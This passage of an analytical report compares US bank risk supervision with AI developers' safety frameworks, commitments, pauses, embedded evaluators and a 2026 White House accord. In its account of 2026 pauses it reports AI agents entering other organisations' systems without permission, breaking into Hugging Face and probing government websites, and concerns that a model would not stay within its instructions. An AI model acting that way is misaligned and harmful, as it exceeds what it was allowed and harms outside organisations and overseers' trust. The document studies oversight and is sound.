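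Supervisors can still issue findings about some nonfinancial weaknesses. The agencies mention outdated operating systems and slow security patching, which attackers often exploit and other controls may not offset. A significant risk of disruption to a bank's computer systems can therefore justify a finding if it is likely enough to cause serious losses. By contrast, the ECB asked its banks in July to revise their plans for AI-driven attacks without first establishing that each faced a material loss.

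The opponents persuaded the agencies on one point, and the final rule leaves individual bankers under the old standard. The proposed definition of an unsafe practice would have applied to them too. Since one person can rarely do material damage to a huge bank, a manager there could have made reckless loans without consequence, moved to a smaller bank and done it again.

The statistical studies can't settle this dispute, because none of them compares examiners who concentrate on procedures with examiners who concentrate on financial condition. They give the agencies some support. In the inspections with the clearest effects, in Italy and Portugal, examiners looked at actual loans, and the mandates that achieved least concerned how a bank was organised. But those studies also found that supervision worked when examiners looked closely and acted on what they saw. The case for the new rule depends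 on examiners using the time they save on paperwork to do more of both. An agency that only issued fewer findings would be closer to the thrift office in 1983.

### How many banks would leave the heightened standards

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion of assets to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight (American Banker, *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks*) and the number of groups that own them from 31 to five (Mondaq, *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*). The counts differ because some groups own more than one covered bank, as the OCC explains in a footnote.

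The proposal doesn't appear to be final. Comments closed on 2 March 2026, and the OCC's list of final rules for the year, which runs to 1 September, doesn't include it. A compliance vendor dates an amendment to 9 June, but this is probably a separate rule that the OCC published in April, exactly 60 days earlier, to stop supervisors from criticising banks over risks to their reputation.

The OCC describes the existing standards as extremely prescriptive, down to what internal audit must put in its reports. Banks below the new threshold could design their own arrangements, and their directors would have more time for strategy and major risks. The OCC would still expect these banks to manage risk well, and it could bring a particularly complex one back under the standards, though it says this is for extraordinary circumstances.

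The OCC estimates that record-keeping takes 3,776 hours for each covered bank, or roughly two employees working full time for a year. A bank with more than $50 billion of assets can afford that. The OCC doesn't estimate the time of directors and executives or the cost of building the required systems, which banks would say is the real burden.

The $700 billion threshold also looks high compared with past failures. Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank were each less than half that size when they failed. The OCC supervised neither, and Silicon Valley Bank's troubles show that written limits alone wouldn't have been enough. Still, banks of their size have caused serious trouble, and the OCC's argument that only the very largest banks justify these standards doesn't explain why a national bank of similar size should be exempt.

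If the OCC adopts the change, twenty-six groups would leave the standards, and researchers could for the first time study a set of large banks whose supervisor has stopped expecting a detailed risk appetite framework. If the banks keep their limits and continue to act on breaches, that would suggest they now value the practice for its own sake. If they loosen the limits or report to directors less often, supervision was probably sustaining the practice. The test would have flaws, since the Federal Reserve would still require many of the parent companies to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, and the August rule has changed examinations at the same time. Researchers would also need access to documents that the banks and the OCC keep confidential.

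## How do AI developers' own frameworks compare with what banks must have?

The OCC's heightened standards specify what a large national bank's risk framework must contain, including how often business units report on their limits. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what goes into theirs, but most parts of a bank's framework have some counterpart in the AI documents. This comparison covers only written commitments, and a company may manage risk better or worse than its published policy suggests.

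The AI developers' frameworks date from different times. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was working on a replacement by August 2026, but it still linked to the 2025 framework when it classified its model Astra on 1 September. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with nine others, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Those three companies may have revised theirs since.

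Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate documents written to satisfy new laws, but OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Item by item

The bank column below follows the OCC's heightened standards and ordinary US bank examination.

| Practice | Large US national bank | Nearest counterpart at AI developers | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk appetite | A board-approved statement with numerical limits | Capability thresholds, sometimes with a description of the harm to prevent | No developer combines the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept |
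| Limits and stop rules | A written procedure for every breach | Promises to delay or halt a model | Many depend on competitors or on the company's own judgement |
| Key risk indicators | Reports against limits at least quarterly | Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do | Few thresholds are numerical, and most companies set no testing schedule |
| Board reporting | Reports from the risk function at least quarterly | Anthropic's Risk Reports, every three to six months | Fairly similar on paper |
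| Independent risk function | A chief risk executive whose hiring, removal and pay the board approves | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy doesn't say who appoints or can dismiss the officer |
| Internal audit | A separate department that tests controls | Anthropic's internal reviews and a roughly annual outside check of procedures | Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve frameworks 0% for internal audit |
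| Outside examination | Examiners with a legal right to see records | Outside reviewers and testers | The company chooses them, and they can't order changes |
| Publication | Limits and examination findings stay confidential | Public frameworks and risk reports | AI developers disclose more |

AI developers do better than banks on publication. Anthropic promises to publish its Risk Reports, note each redaction and give at least 200 employees the unredacted text. A bank keeps its risk limits confidential, but an examiner reads them. Publication partly makes up for AI developers' lack of an examiner, though readers can't demand the records behind a report.

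### One threshold and what it leaves open

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold specifies the users and the harm, but not how much help is significant, which test would show it, or what result would meet the threshold.

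By contrast, the invented bank's limit specifies an event (a two-point rise in interest rates), a quantity (the resulting losses) and a maximum ($2.4 billion). Two people with the same figures would agree on whether the bank was over the limit.

An AI developer could write a similar limit. Suppose it asked biology undergraduates to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. The limit might be that students using the model complete at most 20 percent more tasks than students using only a search engine. If a model exceeded that limit, the company would have to restrict it within a week and tell the board. These numbers are invented. The trial could take months, and nobody knows how closely success at harmless tasks predicts success with a weapon. But the company could no longer wait until it had seen the results to decide what "significantly" meant.

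Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Under the current policy, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately be the judges.

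Anthropic's most numerical threshold shows why it is cautious. The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is for progress to double in speed, for reasons that plausibly include the automation. Suppose developers normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. Outsiders can dispute a definition this precise more easily than one that relies on a word like "significantly".

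OpenAI took several weeks to decide whether Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company first thought Astra might meet this description, then confirmed on 1 September, after further tests, that it did. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. A bank with a weekly figure can tell sooner where it stands, although the figure can rest on a bad assumption, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

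OpenAI's framework is also vague about how good its protections must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance. AI Lab Watch still prefers the new framework to the old one, partly because it gives more attention to models that act against their developers' intentions inside the company.

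### No common unit of risk

A bank can express most of its risks as potential losses of money and compare each with its capital. Its directors can therefore compare the risk on bonds with the risk on property loans, and decide to take less of one so the bank can take more of the other. AI developers' frameworks have no common unit like this, so if a model reaches a "high" level in both biology and cyberattacks, directors can't tell from the labels which risk is worse or how much risk the company is taking in total.

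*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), from a project based at the University of Oxford, compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices. Under the standards, an organisation uses its analysis to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. The companies' frameworks rely mainly on test results and rarely explain what a result implies about likelihood or severity. The researchers also found it unclear whether levels with similar names represented similar risk.

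The frameworks compared well with the standards in some respects. Anthropic and Microsoft first run a quick check and start a deeper one if the results look worrying, a practice that general standards rarely describe. Some frameworks also include outside testing of models, and some include reporting of serious incidents. The standards are often abstract, and the main ones are reviewed only every five years, which is a long time in AI. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two instead of replacing the frameworks.

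### Rules for stopping

A risk limit matters most when obeying it is expensive. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause regardless of what others did. It now commits to delaying a model that can automate AI research if either of two conditions holds. The first is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing.

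Stelling and colleagues scored none of the twelve frameworks above 50 percent on commitments to halt. OpenAI promised to stop further development at its Critical level if it lacked adequate safeguards, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its precautions failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risk was "material and unjustifiable", which would allow it to keep the system running even then.

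OpenAI's framework also lets it consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate. The Financial Stability Board warns banks against simply copying their competitors' limits, but the case for looking at competitors is stronger in AI. A bank that lends less to property developers reduces its own losses whatever other banks do. An AI developer that withholds a model may prevent little harm if an attacker can use a competitor's equally capable one. However, if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

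Anthropic's policy contains a partial safeguard against this. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers, the Risk Report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can choose some of its directors. The report must also describe the risk in absolute terms, so readers can see how much risk the company is accepting even if it blames competitors.

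### Who decides and who can object

For ordinary decisions, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and any resulting plans for development or release, then inform the board and the trust. This is normal by bank standards, since a bank's board approves the risk appetite but not every loan. Anthropic's board likewise approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

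The larger difference is in who can challenge the executives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions, oversees how the company carries out its policy and interprets the policy when it is unclear. A bank's three lines of defence separate these tasks so that nobody reviews a decision they helped make. Anthropic's policy also doesn't require the board to approve the officer's dismissal, whereas the OCC's standards require this for a chief risk executive. The policy does protect employees who report violations and lets them bypass the officer.

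Few other AI companies describe an equivalent position. Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive responsible for risk and found one described in detail only at Anthropic. OpenAI relies on a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The post says the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear which ones must go to the group.

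Anthropic's rules on outside review are more detailed than its rules on internal independence. A reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company and receives the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. The company asks for public comments within 30 days. But a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges able to automate AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The trust can request a review in other cases. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

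A review under these rules would be more public than a bank examination. It would also be easier to ignore, because the reviewer can recommend a correction but has no equivalent of the "matter requiring attention" that bank examiners use to require one.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that campaigns for stronger AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, such as whether it defines an acceptable level of risk or gives internal auditors a role. A framework receives 0 percent for a subject it doesn't mention, 25 percent for a partial treatment with few details, and 100 percent only for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each criterion has a weight within one of four areas, and the areas count equally.

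One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two colleagues then checked all the results. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

| Stelling and colleagues' scores | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
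| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice from any company on each criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best commitment on every criterion. It might take Anthropic's testing schedule, OpenAI's methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities and Amazon's account of its security. Such a company would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each commitment comes from a real company, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible, though a small company might struggle to afford all of them.

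Governance has the largest gap between the best practices and the median, at 55 percentage points. Appointing a risk executive or giving auditors a role requires no scientific breakthrough, and banks did both long ago. In risk analysis, however, even the imaginary company scores only 39 percent, which suggests that developers don't yet know how to meet some of the criteria, or that none of them wants to commit to doing so. No framework described a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all twelve scored 10 percent or less on that.

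The researchers derived their criteria from practices in several high-risk industries and call them an aspirational benchmark. They scored no banks. Anthropic's 34 percent therefore doesn't mean that the company manages risk a third as well as a bank. A bank might also score badly if they judged it only on its public documents.

The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, so it could gain marks for a threshold far too high to be useful. It could also have good controls that it doesn't publish, or break the promises that earned its score. The researchers acknowledge these limitations. A low score is still informative about accountability, because outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it hasn't made.

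The study is also not fully independent. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper, and three of the Oxford comparison's authors also worked at SaferAI, so agreement between these works is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they cover version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The newer Risk Reports and outside reviews would probably raise its score, while the weaker commitment to pause would lower it.

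Rankings that assess the companies, and not just their framework documents, can produce a different order. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, graded companies on 33 indicators, including their research and what they disclose about their models. Anthropic received the best grade, a C-plus. The index and a separate scorecard by AI Lab Watch both ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit promises, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. No company came close to full marks on any of these measures.

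### Should a framework state an acceptable probability of catastrophe?

Most of the low scores for risk analysis are due to the lack of a risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer should first state how much risk is acceptable, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. It cites aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

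The tolerance would then determine how well a model's safeguards must work. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For a given tolerance, a more dangerous model needs better safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, a developer accepts 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, or one every thousand years on average. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try to use its model to make a weapon, and that each group that gets past the safeguards has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If every group got past, the developer would expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 catastrophes a year. To stay within its tolerance, it can let through at most 0.001 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 percent of the groups, or one in 400. If a new model doubled each group's chance of success, the developer could let through at most one in 800.

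The usual objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Safeguards could let through one group in four if the true chance of success were 0.02 percent, but only one in 4,000 if it were 20 percent. A developer that can't tell which estimate is right can't derive a useful requirement from its tolerance. Aviation regulators have decades of data on flights and component failures, but no such record exists for AI-enabled pandemics.

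Campos and colleagues accept that full quantification is difficult and suggest describing severity in words for now. For example, a company might accept no more than a 10 percent chance a year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This doesn't answer the main objection, because the company would still have to estimate the probability, which is harder to estimate than severity. They propose asking panels of experts to estimate how likely each step leading to a disaster is, supported by measurements of what models can do. That would make the reasoning clearer, but there are no past disasters to check the experts' estimates against.

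Meta and xAI have started on the necessary modelling. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with publishing scenarios for each outcome it wants to prevent, and xAI with setting out five steps by which AI could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. xAI also specified a level of harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company gave probabilities for its scenarios, and xAI did not set a risk tolerance for losing control of a model.

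Financial practice partly supports both sides. The EU's Solvency II sets an insurer's main capital requirement high enough that it should cover losses in all but the worst year in 200. Lawmakers chose that probability, which fits Campos and colleagues' view that regulators, not companies, should ideally set the tolerance. But insurers calculate the requirement from long records of claims and market prices. Bank regulators don't cap the probability of failure, which nobody can measure. The invented bank's limit on interest-rate losses doesn't include a probability either.

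An explicit tolerance could still be useful when the estimates are rough. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states one, and outsiders can more easily challenge a stated level or notice when the company raises it. But a company could adjust its assumptions until the estimate falls below the tolerance. Silicon Valley Bank did this with its deposit assumption, even though examiners could read its models. An AI developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be even easier to adjust, so a tolerance would be of little use unless someone outside the company checked the calculation.

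Developers could set numerical limits on their safeguards even if they can't estimate the risk of a catastrophe. For example, they can measure how often skilled testers get past a filter, or how quickly the company detects a dangerous request. Yet Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. Anthropic goes part of the way in its current policy by promising filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

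A fixed percentage would have problems too, because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they spend. A developer could meet a 1 percent limit by hiring worse testers. Banks are also tempted to underestimate their own losses, so supervisors require them to compare their estimates with actual results. An AI limit would need a similar rule, such as a minimum number of hours of testing by people the company doesn't choose.

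## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

A developer can publish a good framework and then ignore it, so conduct matters as well as wording. AI developers have made promises in their own policies, at an international summit and to two US administrations. They have kept some, broken others and rewritten a few before those became hard to keep. Some companies never acted on theirs. Even a kept promise is weak evidence that promising changes conduct, because the company may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

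### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. They agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to check compliance.

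Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met it. Two researchers scored all sixteen companies separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team discussed the remaining cases.

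The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple scored 13. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with about 41 percent for the other ten.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent, but only the lower one fits its other figures. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two must have met one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 percent.

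The study is a better guide to what companies disclose than to what they do. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish what they did. A company that protects its weights well also has some reason not to describe how. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no such models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

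The pattern of scores suggests that companies acted partly out of self-interest. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that their safety teams had adequate authority or resources. In November 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, a reporter asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments. Only a handful answered publicly, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, which also noted that companies may have had reasons other than the pledge for what they did. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they changed because of their promise.

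### Frameworks that never appeared

The promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, ten from those sixteen companies and one each from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. The six original signatories missing from the count were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi.

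These failures differ in importance. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit and was no longer competing at the frontier. Mistral's and Zhipu's failures are harder to excuse because both companies kept releasing capable models that anyone can download. Every developer usually ranked at the very top published a framework, though not always on time. Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

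Other parts of the Seoul text are too vague to establish whether a company has broken them. The signatories promised transparency but didn't specify when they would publish anything. Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on it about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

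A promise can be hard to check even when it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. If Fortune's sources were right, this is one of the clearest cases of a broken promise. But OpenAI had not set a yearly schedule or promised to publish what the team received, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist.

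### The pause that Anthropic promised and withdrew

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, which applied regardless of what its competitors did.

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced Anthropic's earlier commitment with promises to delay, depending on competitors' progress and precautions. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic now offers its stricter safety standards as recommendations for the industry.

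Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that a developer acting alone can't control the risk from its competitors' models. It also says that a developer that stopped development would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports.

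Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement: its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade governments and other companies to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

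The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have foreseen competition just as easily in 2023, when it adopted the policy unilaterally. A promise to act alone matters most when competitors won't follow. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what people thought it had promised. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic still broke promises that others had relied on, which will make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder to reach. He credits the company for announcing the change openly before it mattered. It seems fairest to say that Anthropic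 rewrote its commitment. Rewriting a commitment publicly does less damage than quietly ignoring it, although people who had counted on the pause lose it either way.

Anthropic had adjusted its limits before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the threats its next security standard had to withstand, and it put that standard into effect later that month. Anthropic explains that the dangers in question were more likely to come from users who got past the model's safeguards than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be correct, but if a company can narrow a standard just before it takes effect, the company will rarely breach it.

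Anthropic has also met a safety goal early under the new policy. Its public roadmap included a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. By 1 January 2027, the method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who attack the filters for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026. The goal was specific and had a deadline, which makes it better than most commitments in the field. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and it describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments".

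### Pauses in 2026, and what caused them

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed profitable models without a legal order, which suggests that voluntary commitments have some value. The delays came amid reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, between July and September, that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

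OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU attributes that decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

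Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for security and staffing changes. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" these measures have caused. Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier, so he was telling new shareholders that some revenue would come later.

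These decisions are evidence for self-governance, but much weaker evidence for the frameworks, because the incidents explain most of the timing. OpenAI stopped training in the weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and again after the discovery about government websites.

The strongest evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI comes from early August, when the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls while it was still deciding whether the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. This matches its promise to stop development at that level if it lacks adequate safeguards. But the attack on Hugging Face had just given OpenAI unusually vivid evidence of what its agents could do, and it would have been under pressure to act even without the framework.

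The framework explains less about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, but the researchers were worried about whether this model would stay within its instructions. The framework does ask for protections against a model that acts against its developer's intentions, so the decision was consistent with it, but no published threshold required OpenAI to withhold the model.

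Amodei described Anthropic's delay in November as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent actions as first steps towards the legislation he wants Congress to pass. The delay also came four weeks after an election that made such legislation more likely.

A capability threshold is supposed to make a company stop before a model harms anyone, but OpenAI's pauses came after outsiders had suffered break-ins. The frameworks may still have helped by giving employees a document to cite when they wanted to stop, but only people inside the companies could confirm that.

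### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic made a doubtful start by naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which would also pay it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

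The terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October were much better. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

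Anthropic likened the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR's access is similar, but it can't order Anthropic to correct anything, and it is there because Anthropic invited it. In mid-October it was the only evaluator with such terms. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Even so, within five weeks of the pledge Anthropic had let in a credible evaluator on terms close to those it had promised.

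On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all do serious work on AI safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi shows how far their access falls short of an employee's. Apollo has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

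None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its obligations under a later White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. thezvi concludes that OpenAI appears to be retreating from that pledge. OpenAI has carried out part of it so far and could still do the rest, since it calls the agreements a first phase and plans further work with Transluce in early 2027.

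A dispute over dismissals makes that harder to judge. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. All three have since criticised the November terms as a retreat. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know what evaluators need. Whichever account is right, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

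Better access also won't solve the scientific problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to use a test to learn much about how a model will behave in other settings. An embedded evaluator can at least read records of how a model behaved in actual use and ask staff why they released it.

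### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control, similar to those used in banking. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure managers fix any problems.

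The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to National Law Review, it contains no penalties, appoints no agency to supervise compliance and leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor. The companies choose their auditors and needn't publish the audit reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, although Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

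Some dates were added to the accord on 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) reproduces the White House's account of the meeting.

| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
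| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, and anyone will be able to ask in February whether each company has an auditor. The dates are less useful for judging quality. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for completing an audit. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The accord sets only a target for the board committee, which has to confront managers if an audit goes badly. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators at work or under contract, so the other four companies probably have more to do to meet the deadlines.

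### Government review before release

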